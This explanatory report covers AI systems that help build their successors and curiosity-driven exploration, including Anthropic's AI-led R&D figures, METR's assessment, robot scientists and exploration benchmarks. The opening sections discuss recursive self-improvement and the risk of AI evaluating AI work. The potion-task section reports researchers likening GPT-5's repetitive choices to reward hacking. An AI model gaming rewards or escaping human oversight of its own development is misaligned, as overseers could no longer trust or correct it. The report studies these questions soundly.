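AlphaZero and Absolute Zero each generate data for the network being trained. Companies also use finished models for research that shapes the next ones. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking how much of this research AI performs, how well people oversee the AI agents involved, and how the company divides its computing power.

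Anthropic rated its research and development work on a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involved) to AL5 (no human involved). At AL4 ("leads"), an AI system can do most of a task from start to finish after a high-level instruction, while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude had reached AL4 for 26% of the work by August, up from less than 1% in February. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction, and over 90% of the work was at that level or higher. About 30,000 agents were working on the company's most-used internal platform at any one time.

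Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the index as a prototype that Anthropic based on internal records, including Slack messages. Claude had not reached AL5 in any area the company measured. At that level, it would have to identify a problem, decide what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and put it into use, all without human involvement. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledged that AI companies have no standard method for such measurements and that it is risky to have AI systems evaluate work done by AI.

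"Leads" also means less here than in ordinary speech, because a person still gives the instruction. If an engineer asks Claude to find out why a new model makes mistakes in long calculations, Claude may choose the experiments and write the practice problems, but the engineer chose the question. Research and development covers far more than training data, so the 26% figure does not mean that Claude selects 26% of what its successor learns from.

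Outside evidence came in November from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, which had spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic's research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been rising about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. In informal polls and interviews, staff who used the strongest internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive, but such estimates are hard to interpret.

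METR's account of how AI helps matters more for premise 1 than the speed does. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes METR as having been told that the gains come mainly from AI assisting people, not from fully autonomous work, though METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon play a larger part. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.) Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised another finding, that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

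Readers can check little of this for themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a notice that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. McCandlish defended the cuts, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, had already warned in *When AI Builds AI* that knowledge of automated AI research depends almost entirely on what companies decide to release. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) add in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that benchmark scores may not reflect how much of the real work AI has taken over, and they propose other measures, such as the share of research spending that goes to capital.

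Even if Claude chose training data without help, the data would train a different set of weights and leave its own unchanged. Whether the learner chose its own data again depends on where we draw the learner's boundary. If "Claude" means the whole line of models, it did. If it means one model, an older model chose the data, and the new model is still learning from what others selected.

### The vacation test

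In the interview with Sequoia Capital, Javed gave a simple test for this, which is to ask who would generate the data if the engineers at OpenAI, Anthropic and the other AI companies went on vacation.

Javed was talking about synthetic data, which is produced by programs instead of people. The interviewer, Sonya Huang, had suggested that companies could make as much of it as they needed. Javed replied that a program can also produce data that makes a model worse, so a human has to decide which data is good. Huang asked whether a drop in the model's error could settle that instead. He gave the example of a drone that navigates by echoes, as a bat does. Someone would have to understand how that works before they could create suitable data, but a drone that learned from its own flights wouldn't need that expert. Huang also mentioned self-driving cars that learn mostly in simulation. Javed said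 that engineers had to keep correcting those simulations when they failed to match the real world, and asked why the agent shouldn't do that itself.

The same test can be applied to the other sources of data:

| Source | Who chose the question | Who produced the answer | Who judged it | While the engineers are away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Authors, and engineers who selected the text | Authors | A fixed formula | Training goes on until the text runs out |
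| Demonstrations | People | People or a stronger model | A fixed formula | No new ones, unless other people or models write them |
| Reinforcement learning on set tasks | People | The model | Raters, or a checker that people built | New attempts at the old questions |
| Self-play | The program, within a game people chose | The program | The rules | New games indefinitely |
| Absolute Zero | The model, within three kinds of task | The model | Python | New tasks and new attempts |
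| AI-led research | Mostly people, at the top level | Largely the model | People and tests | Agents finish the work they have, then need new instructions |

Absolute Zero partly answers Javed, because no person decides which of its tasks are good. But it works only where a computer can check the answer. Javed's point still holds for physical tasks like his, because the model won't learn how echoes come back from the walls of a real warehouse by running programs in Python, however many it invents.

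The test also has weaknesses. A webcam pointed at a street would keep producing new data while everyone was away, but a model trained on the recordings would be as passive as before. The test also covers only engineers, but Cursor's Tab model learns from what its users do, and they would keep typing while the engineers were away in August.

It also doesn't matter here who set up the training before leaving it to run. AlphaZero could not have played its games without the training program that engineers wrote. Counting that against AlphaZero would be unfair unless we did the same to people, who also depend on parents, teachers and authors.

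A better test is whether, with the engineers away, the data would change depending on what the system had learned. The webcam and pretraining both fail. The traffic, for example, is the same whatever the model knows. Reinforcement learning on set tasks passes in part, because the answers change as the model learns but the questions don't. In self-play and Absolute Zero, both change. This version of the test also gives a clearer reason to doubt premise 1 as a general statement, since many models go through several of these stages in sequence.

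Neither version of the test shows what a model can do after training. An Absolute Zero model invents many of its own training tasks, but if someone released it as a chatbot without tools, it could not look anything up.

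## How machines have been built to seek information

Machines that seek new experience have existed since at least 1991, when Schmidhuber's *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* described a program that learned to choose actions by how much it expected to learn from them. The claim that AI systems cannot seek new experience is therefore false if it is about machines in general. Researchers have since built information-seeking machines for video games, yeast genetics and data analysis. The designs differ mainly in how they measure learning, and one of the obvious measures works very badly.

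### Rewarding surprise

Schmidhuber's program had a world model, which predicted what the program would observe after each action, and a controller, which chose the actions. Other researchers had often trained such models on the results of random actions. This wastes time on parts of the world that the model already predicts well, and on parts where it is unlikely to improve.

Schmidhuber's first idea was to reward the controller whenever the world model made a wrong prediction. This is a curiosity reward, meaning a reward for novelty, surprise or improved prediction instead of success at an assigned task. The controller learns to bring about situations that the world model predicts badly. The world model then trains on those situations and gets better at predicting them, so they bring less reward and the controller moves on, which Schmidhuber compared to boredom.

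Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, applied the idea to the video games Super Mario Bros. and VizDoom. Predicting every pixel of the next image is hard, and much of what moves on the screen has nothing to do with the player. The researchers therefore trained a network to infer which action the agent had taken from the images before and after it. The agent had to predict only the features this network had learned to use. When the game seldom gave rewards, curiosity let the agent reach its goal with far fewer interactions. The agent also explored efficiently with no reward from the game, and what it had learned on earlier levels helped it explore new ones faster.

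Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, then tested agents whose only reward was prediction error in 54 standard environments, including Atari games. The agents did surprisingly well, and in many games the curiosity reward closely matched the game's own scoring. One likely reason is that games, unlike most real tasks, are usually designed with something new behind each obstacle, so a player who looks for surprises also advances.

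### The noisy screen

Rewarding prediction error fails when part of the world is random. Suppose an agent is in a room with a screen and a lamp. The screen turns black or white at random every second. The lamp's switch works 97% of the time.

We can measure the agent's error by its surprise, in bits. For the screen, it can never do better than to give each colour a probability of 0.5, so its surprise stays at 1 bit for ever. It also starts at 1 bit for the lamp, since it doesn't yet know what the switch does. Once it has learned this, its average surprise is

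−0.97 log₂ 0.97 − 0.03 log₂ 0.03 ≈ 0.2 bits

If the agent learns about the lamp over a few sessions, the rewards might look like this, in bits:

| Session | Lamp: reward for error | Lamp: reward for progress | Screen: reward for error | Screen: reward for progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | – | 1.0 | – |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |

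An agent rewarded for error has no reason at first to prefer either object. But as it learns about the lamp, the lamp's reward falls to a fifth of the screen's, so the agent ends up watching the screen and learning nothing. An agent rewarded for progress gets a total of 0.8 bits from the lamp and nothing from the screen. After the fourth session neither object gives it any more reward, so if the room also has a radio that it doesn't yet understand, it will go to that.

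Researchers call this the noisy TV problem, and Burda and colleagues demonstrated that rewards for prediction error can work poorly in random environments. Pathak and colleagues' method avoids part of the problem. A screen that changes by itself doesn't indicate what the agent did, so the agent doesn't have to predict it. But if the agent had a remote control that switched to a random channel, the new picture would indicate that it had pressed the button, and the problem could return.

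Schmidhuber's solution in 1991 was to reward improvement. He added a module that learned how reliable the world model's predictions were, and rewarded the controller in proportion to the change in that reliability. Rewarding progress also helps with things that are learnable but very difficult, because the agent can start where it learns quickly instead of being drawn to the difficult things immediately, as it would be by a reward for error.

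He tested the program in an artificial world with 100 states, where some responses were random and others predictable. The world model's error on the predictable responses fell up to ten times faster than with random search, because the program soon concentrated on the states where its predictions could still improve.

Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, who studies curiosity in machines, developed the idea further with colleagues. *WorldLLM* (Levy, Colas and colleagues, 2025) describes one version that rewards an agent for the absolute change in its prediction error, so the agent is rewarded when its predictions get worse as well as when they get better. This draws it back to things it is forgetting. Ten and colleagues used a similar measure to predict which monsters people would choose to study.

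However, progress is harder to measure than error. Suppose the screen happens to be black in seven of its first ten flashes. The agent may start to expect black, then revise that expectation as more white flashes appear. It has learned nothing useful, but each change in its error counts as progress if only the size of the change matters. A common remedy is to average over groups of similar events, but then a person or program has to decide which events are similar.

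Another approach is to choose the action with the highest expected information gain, which is how much the agent predicts the action will reduce its uncertainty. Looking at the screen then has no value, even the first time, if every theory the agent is considering gives black and white equal odds. This approach needs a list of possible theories and a probability for each. An agent that sees only the pixels of a video game has no such list, but a geneticist sometimes does.

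### A robot that chose its own experiments

*Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist* (2004) describes a robot that Ross King and his colleagues at Aberystwyth in Wales built to investigate yeast genes. Yeast makes certain amino acids through a chain of chemical reactions, each of which depends on an enzyme encoded by one or more genes. A strain that lacks one of these genes can't grow on basic food, but it may grow if someone adds a chemical from further along the chain. The chemicals that restore growth show which step the missing gene controls.

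Aberystwyth University's *Proof of Principle Experiments* explains that the robot had eight such strains and nine chemicals. Adding the chemicals singly or in pairs gave 45 possible experiments per strain, or 360 in total. Doing them all would have taken more than 180 days, but the robot had five rounds, or about ten days. The choice of chemicals also mattered because the most expensive cost over 900 times as much as the cheapest.

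Each hypothesis stated that a particular gene encoded a particular enzyme, and had a probability of being correct. A logical model of the reactions predicted whether the strain would grow if the hypothesis was true. King, Young and colleagues (2005), in *The Robot Scientist Project*, give the rule for choosing among experiments. For each one, the program estimated what the whole investigation would cost if it did that experiment next:

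expected cost ≈ *C* + *m* × [*p* × *J*(growth) + (1 − *p*) × *J*(no growth)]

Here *C* is the price of the experiment, *m* is the average price of the others, and *p* is the probability that the strain will grow. *J* is roughly the number of further experiments needed after each result to identify the correct hypothesis.

For example, suppose there are eight equally likely hypotheses and other experiments cost £100 on average. Experiment A costs £50 and always rules out four hypotheses. Separating the remaining four takes two more experiments, so the expected cost is 50 + 100 × 2 = £250. Experiment B costs £10 and has a one-in-eight chance of identifying the correct hypothesis. Otherwise it leaves seven, which take about three more experiments to separate. Its expected cost is 10 + 100 × ⅞ × 3 = £272.50, so the program chooses A. If A cost £80, the program would choose B.

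King and his colleagues compared this rule with always doing the cheapest remaining experiment and with choosing at random. The robot's rule cost a third as much as cheapest-first and a hundredth as much as random choice. Hayadan, a science news site, reports that these savings are for reaching 70% accuracy. Final accuracy was 79.5% with the robot's rule, 73.9% with cheapest-first and 57.4% with random choice. Much of the hundredfold saving probably came from avoiding the expensive chemicals, since random choice ignores price.

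The team also gave the task to nine graduate computer scientists and biologists. The best of them needed about as many rounds as the robot to reach a given accuracy, according to a finding quoted in *Refining Metabolic Network Models in the Robot Scientist Project* (Craven, 2009). People still carried the trays of yeast to and from the incubators, but King and colleagues say that no human intellect went into designing the experiments or interpreting the results.

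All this work rediscovered what biologists already knew, so the team could score the answers. The next robot, Adam, was fully automatic and looked for something new. *Supporting Online Material*, the supplement to the 2009 report on Adam, describes how the robot worked. Adam's model of yeast contained reactions for which no one had identified the gene. Adam picked reactions that the yeast seemed to need for normal growth, found genes for the same kind of enzyme in other organisms, and searched for similar genes in yeast. Each match became a hypothesis. Adam then grew normal yeast and yeast without the gene, with and without a relevant chemical, and checked whether the chemical affected the two strains differently.

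Craven reports that Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes and its results supported 12 hypotheses that had no previous evidence. One of the enzymes helps fungi make the amino acid lysine. Biologists had studied it since the 1950s without establishing which genes encode it. Adam linked it to three genes, one of which a database already listed, and the team's own laboratory tests supported all three.

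Adam also made at least one likely mistake. It concluded that a gene called BCY1 encodes an enzyme that breaks down the amino acid glutamine, because removing the gene changed growth in the expected way with all 11 chemicals tested. But BCY1 is known to help control other enzymes, which may explain the changes. Adam's model didn't include genes that control enzymes, so it couldn't propose or test this explanation.

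Adam tested the hypotheses behind its discoveries with whatever available chemicals were within two reactions of the enzyme. This made the tests relevant, but Adam didn't rank them by how much each would reveal, so the discoveries don't show that it was good at choosing experiments. The evidence for good choices comes from the earlier task, which Adam repeated with slightly better results than the first robot.

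People chose beforehand the organism Adam would study (yeast), the model of yeast metabolism, the stock of chemicals, the use of growth as a measurement and the form of every hypothesis. Within those limits, Adam ran experiments that nobody had individually requested and discovered facts that nobody had given it.

### Language models that test their own theories

Adam reasoned with formal logic about one organism. A language model has general knowledge from its training, so it can suggest tasks or theories in a much wider range of settings. An early example was Voyager, a 2023 system that used GPT-4 to play the building game Minecraft and propose its own next tasks. When it worked out how to do something, it saved the code to reuse later.

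In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) argue that Voyager's approach falls short of curiosity. Voyager had no component that predicted what the game would do and checked those predictions, so it couldn't choose actions to improve them. An agent like this can collect a hundred recipes without ever trying something just to find out what happens.

WorldLLM, the system that Levy and colleagues built, comes much closer. It has three parts:

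- A language model predicts what will happen after each action, using a list of written theories in its prompt.
- A second language model proposes changes to the theories. The system usually keeps a change if it makes the recent observations more probable.
- A small neural network explores, and its reward for each event is the first model's surprise.

The system explores a text game with water, seeds and young animals. Putting water on a seed makes it grow, a grown plant makes a small herbivore grow, and a large herbivore needs two plants. The game gives no reward. In each of 400 rounds, the explorer collects 150 events for the theories to explain. The language models' weights never change, so all the improvement in prediction comes from the text of the theories.

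Levy and colleagues scored the system's predictions over the whole run, with 0 meaning no better than having no theories and 1 meaning perfect. For the three kinds of growth, the system scored 0.60 to 0.62 when the explorer was rewarded for error and 0.34 to 0.44 when it moved at random. Rewarding progress did worse than moving at random, scoring −0.07 to 0.16.

This seems to be the opposite of what happened with the screen and the lamp. Levy and colleagues explain that the events that were hardest to predict in this game were also the ones worth learning about, partly because their descriptions were longer, and that there was no noisy screen to distract the explorer. Progress was also hard to measure event by event, and the explorer rewarded for progress mostly kept walking up to objects. When the researchers sorted events into six kinds and measured progress for each kind, the scores rose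 to between 0.42 and 0.52. Which reward works better therefore depends on the agent's world, and Levy and colleagues expect their error reward to be less effective in more complex worlds.

The theories helped with some events but not others. Without them, the correct result of watering a seed was never among the model's three most probable predictions. With theories from the error-seeking explorer, it was in the top three 74% of the time, but the figure was only 29% for the large herbivore and 2% for the small one. For picking up an object, the figure fell from 100% to 67%. When the researchers changed the wording of the game's descriptions, the system again failed on every kind of growth, probably because its theories were full of specific examples in the old wording.

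WorldLLM's language models also don't choose any actions; the small network does, and it receives a symbolic description of the room. The system as a whole seeks information, but this doesn't show that a language model would do so if it chose the actions.

AutoDiscovery, which appeared in conference proceedings in 2026, gives a language model a larger role. As Amayuelas and colleagues describe it, the system estimates how strongly the model believes a hypothesis, runs an experiment on real data, and then estimates the belief again. The reward depends on how much the belief changes. A rise from 50% to 90% is a change of about 0.53 bits by one common measure. If the belief stays at 50%, there is no reward, however random the data were. A search program uses these rewards to decide which hypotheses to pursue next. AutoDiscovery has no specific research goal, but people supply the data sets.

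### Five conditions for curiosity

Amayuelas and colleagues want researchers to stop calling every varied or unpredictable system "curious". They propose five conditions, which apply to the whole system and not just to its language model:

1. **Predict the environment.** The system predicts how its surroundings will respond to its actions. Predictions about its own output don't count.
2. **Update from interaction.** These predictions improve during the task because of what the system observes. Knowledge from pretraining or from a fixed collection of documents doesn't count as improvement.
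3. **Act to learn.** The system chooses actions partly because it expects their results to improve its predictions.
4. **Retain the improvement.** What it has learned can still guide its actions after the original observations have left the context.
5. **Choose what to investigate.** The system decides for itself what to try to predict, instead of receiving the question from people or from its surroundings.

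A system that meets the first four criteria is a curious agent by their definition, and the fifth is needed only for open-ended curiosity. An agent that designs its own hypotheses and experiments in a field chosen by people may still meet the first four.

The first condition excludes some systems whose designers call them curious. One method from 2025 gives a language model a bonus for writing answers to which it assigns a low probability. This can make the answers more varied, which is useful, but a model can produce a hundred unusual guesses about a new material without learning anything about it. To meet the third condition, the model would have to compare its theories' predictions for each experiment and run the most informative one.

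The table below shows which conditions each of the systems above meets. Amayuelas and colleagues discuss Voyager, WorldLLM and AutoDiscovery. In the other rows, this report applies their conditions to the earlier designs.

| System | Predict | Update | Act to learn | Retain | Choose what to investigate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidhuber's program | Yes | Yes | Yes, for progress | Yes, in weights | No |
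| Pathak's game agent | Yes | Yes, during training | Yes, for error | Yes, in weights | No |
| The 2004 robot | Yes | Yes | Yes, allowing for cost | Yes, in its hypotheses | No |
| Adam, seeking new genes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes, in its records | Only within a set problem |
| Voyager | No | No | No | Skills, not predictions | Tasks, not predictions |
| WorldLLM | Yes | Yes | Yes, for error | Yes, in written theories | No |
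| AutoDiscovery | Yes | Yes | Yes, for changed beliefs | Yes, in its search record | Partly, within supplied data |

Schmidhuber's program does well by these conditions, as expected, since he co-authored the 2026 paper and the conditions draw heavily on his work. Still, by these conditions machines have been curious for decades, at least in small environments and about questions people chose. No system that Amayuelas and colleagues discuss fully meets the fifth condition.

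Amayuelas and colleagues also answer three objections made in defense of ordinary language-model agents. One is that a model's predictions improve as its context fills up. If a coding agent has just seen that a function returns the wrong date, it can predict the function's next result better than before, although its weights haven't changed. They accept that this can satisfy the first two conditions, but reply that the agent doesn't choose its actions for the sake of such improvement, and that the improvement disappears with the context. They add that changing the prompt can't solve either problem.

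That last claim seems too strong, given their verdict on WorldLLM. WorldLLM's theories are pieces of text that it puts into a prompt, and they count as lasting knowledge because it stores and reuses them. A coding agent could likewise keep a file of predictions and choose the test that would best separate two explanations of a fault. Whether it does so reliably has to be judged from its behaviour, not from the fact that its weights are fixed.

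Another objection is that agents with tools already interact with the world. Amayuelas and colleagues reply that interaction is necessary but not enough, because an agent can receive a result without improving any of its predictions. They are right, as the thermostat example shows.

The remaining objection is that reinforcement learning does change the weights. They reply that these changes usually happen between tasks, so the agent can't use them to revise its beliefs during a task. But earlier training can teach a system how to revise its beliefs, as it did for Lampinen's agents.

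The fourth condition is hard to justify as a requirement for curiosity. A man who can't form lasting memories because of a brain injury may open a drawer to see what is inside. He will have forgotten by the evening, but he was still curious when he opened it. A system that loses everything at the end of a task is also seriously limited, but it may have been acting in order to learn during the task.

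The paper's main claim, that current language-model agents do not explore curiously, also goes further than its evidence. Its detailed verdicts concern systems with separate, inspectable components, such as WorldLLM's explorer. In a general-purpose agent, any calculation about which action would be most informative may happen inside the network. For such cases, Amayuelas and colleagues themselves say the right conclusion is that nobody has demonstrated curiosity, which leaves open whether these agents have it.

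They therefore suggest behavioural tests for the first four conditions. Before each action, the agent predicts the result, and researchers compare its prediction with what happens. They then check whether its predictions about new cases improve more than those of a similar agent that received no observations. To test whether it acts in order to learn, they offer it actions that are about equally useful for the task but differ in how informative they are. It should prefer the more informative one, and the preference should disappear when they remove the reward for learning. Finally, they clear its context. Its predictions should stay accurate if it still has its stored notes, and get worse if the researchers delete those too.

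## Testing whether language models explore

The behavioural tests that Amayuelas and colleagues suggest resemble experiments that other researchers had already begun running on language models. The researchers hide something the model needs to know, such as the rules of a game or which option gives the highest reward, and let the model choose its own actions.

Even a model that acts at random will sometimes discover things, so researchers usually compare the model they are testing with simple programs on the same task. One program chooses at random, a greedy one always takes the option that has given the best results so far, and a third uses a method close to the best possible. A prompt that tells the model to explore can show that it is able to, but researchers have to leave that instruction out to learn whether it explores without being told.

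### Why a greedy chooser gets stuck

Suppose a player has two buttons. Button A pays a point 60% of the time and button B pays 40% of the time, but the player doesn't know this. A greedy player presses each button once and from then on presses whichever has the higher average. The chance that A fails on its first press and B pays is

0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16

A's average is then zero, while B's stays above zero however often B fails afterwards. So in 16% of games the player never goes back to A, the better button.

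The full risk is higher because both buttons fail at first in another 24% of games. If the player then picks at random until one succeeds, it will stay with that button for good, and 40% of the time that button will be B. This adds nearly 10 percentage points to the risk.

A better method gives untested buttons some extra credit. One standard method, called UCB (upper confidence bound), presses the button with the highest value of

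average payout + √(2 ln *t* ÷ *n*)

where *t* is the total number of presses so far and *n* is the number on that button. Suppose A has failed on its only press and B has paid four times out of nine. A's value is 0 + 2.15 and B's is 0.44 + 0.72 = 1.16, so the program tries A again. The extra credit shrinks as a button becomes familiar. Another standard method, Thompson sampling, draws a random guess for each button from the values that fit its results so far, and presses the button with the highest guess. A button with few results has a wide range of possible values, so it sometimes wins.

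### GPT-4 with five buttons

In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 a harder version of the task with five buttons. One button gave a reward 60% of the time and the others 40%. The model had 100 presses, and its prompt always included the results so far. The researchers varied the prompt in five ways, which gave 32 designs. For example, some designs mentioned the need to balance exploring with collecting rewards, and some replaced the raw list of results with each button's average.

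Their main measure was how often a player never pressed the best button in the last 50 rounds. GPT-4 did better than the other two models, and these are some of its results:

| Player | Runs that never chose the best button in the second half | Median reward (0 = always a bad button, 1 = always the best) |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 1% | 0.47 |
| UCB | 2% | 0.55 |
| Greedy | 48% | 0.40 |
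| GPT-4, basic prompt | 50% | 0.63 |
| GPT-4, with a hint to explore | 70% | 0.45 |
| GPT-4, asked for a probability for each button | 0% | 0.33 |
| GPT-4, with a hint, averages and reasoning | 0% | 0.47 |

GPT-4 earned its highest rewards with the basic prompt, even though about half of those runs got stuck. The other runs settled on the best button early by luck and wasted few presses on the rest. The problem became clear in a longer test of 500 rounds, where more than 60% of the runs chose the best button only a handful of times and GPT-4's rewards fell well behind those of the standard methods.

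When GPT-4 had to give a probability for each button, it failed in the opposite way. It kept spreading its presses almost evenly, so it never got stuck but made little use of what it had found out.

The one set-up that worked combined a hint to explore, a summary of each button's results and a repeated instruction to reason step by step. In 40 longer runs with this set-up, GPT-4 got stuck 3% of the time, compared with 12% when it had the raw list instead of the summary. GPT-4 could apparently explore sensibly once another program had summarized the results. But each GPT-4 figure in the table comes from only ten runs, so the difference between 50% and 70% may be chance.

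Krishnamurthy and colleagues also showed players a history of presses and asked for just the next choice. This was a poor test, because UCB chose the least-tried button 46% of the time after one kind of history and 9% after another, even though its method was the same. Exploring is easier to recognise over a whole run.

### Looking for promising elements

The buttons differ only in how often they give a reward, so a player can't use general knowledge to guess which is best. The video game Little Alchemy 2 lets players reason more about what to try. They start with water, fire, earth and air and combine elements in pairs to make new ones. Only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible combinations (about 1.3%) work.

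*Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (Pan, Xie and Wilson, 2025) compared four models with 29,493 human players. Within 500 attempts, people discovered 42 elements on average. Two versions of Llama 3.1 discovered 9 and 25, and GPT-4o discovered 35. But o1, which OpenAI trained to reason before answering, discovered 177.

The researchers examined two reasons a player might choose an element: having seldom used it, and expecting that it might open up many further combinations, which they call empowerment. In the game, "human" leads to 83 new elements and "alien" to only one. People considered both reasons, but GPT-4o and the Llama models mostly chose elements they had seldom used. Making their choices more random led them to try more new combinations, most of which produced nothing. The reasoning model gave empowerment more weight than people did.

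The "too fast" in the title comes from measurements inside the larger Llama model. The signals that best matched its choices and how often it had used an element appeared in the first two layers, while the best match for empowerment appeared only in layer 72. Pan and colleagues concluded that the model chooses before it has computed which elements are promising. Another of their results makes this doubtful, because switching off the unit most closely tied to empowerment made the model rely on empowerment even less. The late signal must therefore have had some influence on its choices.

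The published version adds a reasoning model from DeepSeek. Pan and colleagues found that it repeatedly went back over combinations and past attempts, whereas GPT-4o reasoned briefly. This suggests that training a model to reason can improve its exploration, though o1 and GPT-4o may differ in other ways.

Researchers can also train models directly to explore. Krishnamurthy and colleagues cite several groups that trained networks on records of experts or learning programs at work. The networks then explored in related tasks, much as Lampinen's agents did. Krishnamurthy and colleagues caution that such training is laborious and expensive, and may help only with the kind of task it covers.

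### Choosing which potion to learn

In both of those games, the player knew what counted as success. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) examines a task in which players chose their own goals. It compares 175 people with 50 runs each of Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3 32B and Centaur, a model that other researchers had trained to imitate people in psychology experiments.

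The players could make six potions, each from two or four ingredients in a fixed order. After 12 practice rounds, they had 144 rounds in which they chose a potion, chose the ingredients and found out whether the recipe was right. A random guess had a 1-in-12 chance of being right with two ingredients and a 1-in-24 chance with four. The players then took an unannounced test on all six potions, plus two new ones whose recipes they could infer from the others. People earned nothing extra for learning the recipes.

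The averages were:

| Player | Correct while learning | Correct in final test | Chose a two-ingredient potion | Chose the same potion again | Variety of potions (0 to 1.79) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 64% | 61% | 54% | 1.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 99% | 62% | 53% | 1.51 |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 22% | 93% | 93% | 0.12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7% | 16% | 62% | 93% | 0.12 |
| Qwen3 32B | 68% | 19% | 88% | 94% | 0.20 |
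| Centaur | 26% | 17% | 63% | 35% | 1.41 |

The last column is the entropy of each player's choices, calculated with natural logarithms. It is 0 for a player who always picks the same potion and 1.79 for one who picks all six equally often. The test scores leave out the two new potions, on which people averaged 15% and the models between 4% and 10%.

GPT-5 typically found one easy recipe and kept making that potion. It was right far more often than people while choosing its own goals, but it scored about 22% on the final test, the score expected from a player who knew one recipe and guessed the other five. Qwen behaved similarly. Claude also stuck to one potion, usually without finding the recipe. In most runs it chose two-ingredient potions every time, and in many of the rest it hardly ever did, so it didn't choose the way people do, even though its 62% average for these potions is similar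 to theirs.

People learned more gradually and then cycled through the recipes they knew, as if rehearsing them. Many tried ingredients in the order they appeared on the screen, which saved them from remembering every failed attempt. No model did this nearly as often. People also varied a great deal, while runs of the same model tended to be alike.

Gemini was a clear exception. It varied its goals almost as much as people did, and in the final test it gave nearly every recipe correctly. So even among models from 2025, not all stayed with one potion.

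Molinaro and colleagues compare GPT-5's behaviour to reward hacking, where a system collects rewards in a way that defeats their purpose. This seems harsh, because the prompt described a game in which "you create potions", and GPT-5 did create them. None of the prompts told a model to learn all six recipes, so the experiment doesn't show whether GPT-5 couldn't learn them or didn't try. People weren't told to learn them either, but they may get bored with making the same potion a hundred times.

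Several checks left this picture much the same:

- **Reasoning.** The researchers asked three of the models to reason in up to 100 words before each choice. Gemini's variety rose to 1.70 and Qwen's to 0.73, but GPT-5's fell to 0.04. GPT-5's test score rose only to 32%.
- **Persona.** Telling the models to act like a student taking part for course credit had little effect on GPT-5 or Qwen. Gemini switched potions more often than people did.
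- **Other words.** Replacing potions with acrobatic moves raised Claude's score while learning from 7% to 45%, but it still stuck mostly to one goal. Invented words raised it only to 17%.
- **A newer model.** GPT-5.4 played on a website like the one people had used. It chose the same potion again 84% of the time and scored 18% in the final test. It often repeated ingredients that had already failed.

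The GPT-5.4 result is hard to interpret because the model had to operate a website as well as choose potions. GPT-5 was also at a disadvantage, because it ran at its lowest reasoning setting except when the researchers prompted it to reason. The study is good evidence of how some models from 2025 behaved when nobody told them to explore, but it provides little evidence of what newer models can do with more time to think.

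### Games without instructions

Newer models have been tested on puzzle games that require exploration. The ARC Prize Foundation released the games in March 2026 and describes them in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares. The player can press a few keys, click on a square or undo a move, but gets no instructions and has to learn what these actions do and how to win by trying them. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

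The foundation tested its levels with programs that played at random, to check that luck wouldn't be enough to solve them. It aimed for levels that a random player would solve no more than once in 10,000 attempts, but allowed some easier opening levels.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them completed. Its claim that people can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least two people solved each game, not that every person could. The human standard for a level is roughly the median number of actions among the people who finished it, so it excludes people who gave up.

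A model's score for a level is

(*h* ÷ *a*)²

where *h* is the human number of actions and *a* is the model's, with a limited bonus for beating people. A model that needs twice as many actions as people gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many would get 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first counts for 1/15 of the score and the last for 5/15.

At release the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.40% and GPT-5.4 scored 0.20%. A model would score about 0.5% if it finished only the first level of every five-level game and used about 3.7 times as many actions as people, so Claude's score doesn't mean it solved one game in 200. The foundation attributed the gap between models and people partly to weak exploration and a failure to revise wrong guesses.

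By September, OpenAI's new model had scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with another harness, the Provider Adapter, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Between moves, the standard harness keeps the notes that the model chooses to write. The adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning, and it condenses older material when the conversation gets too long.

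Suppose a model works out on its twelfth move that blue squares are walls but doesn't write this down. With the standard harness, it may have to rediscover this, and the extra moves will look like poor exploration. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported in July that keeping the reasoning and condensing the history tripled the scores of an earlier model, GPT-5.6. With these changes, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

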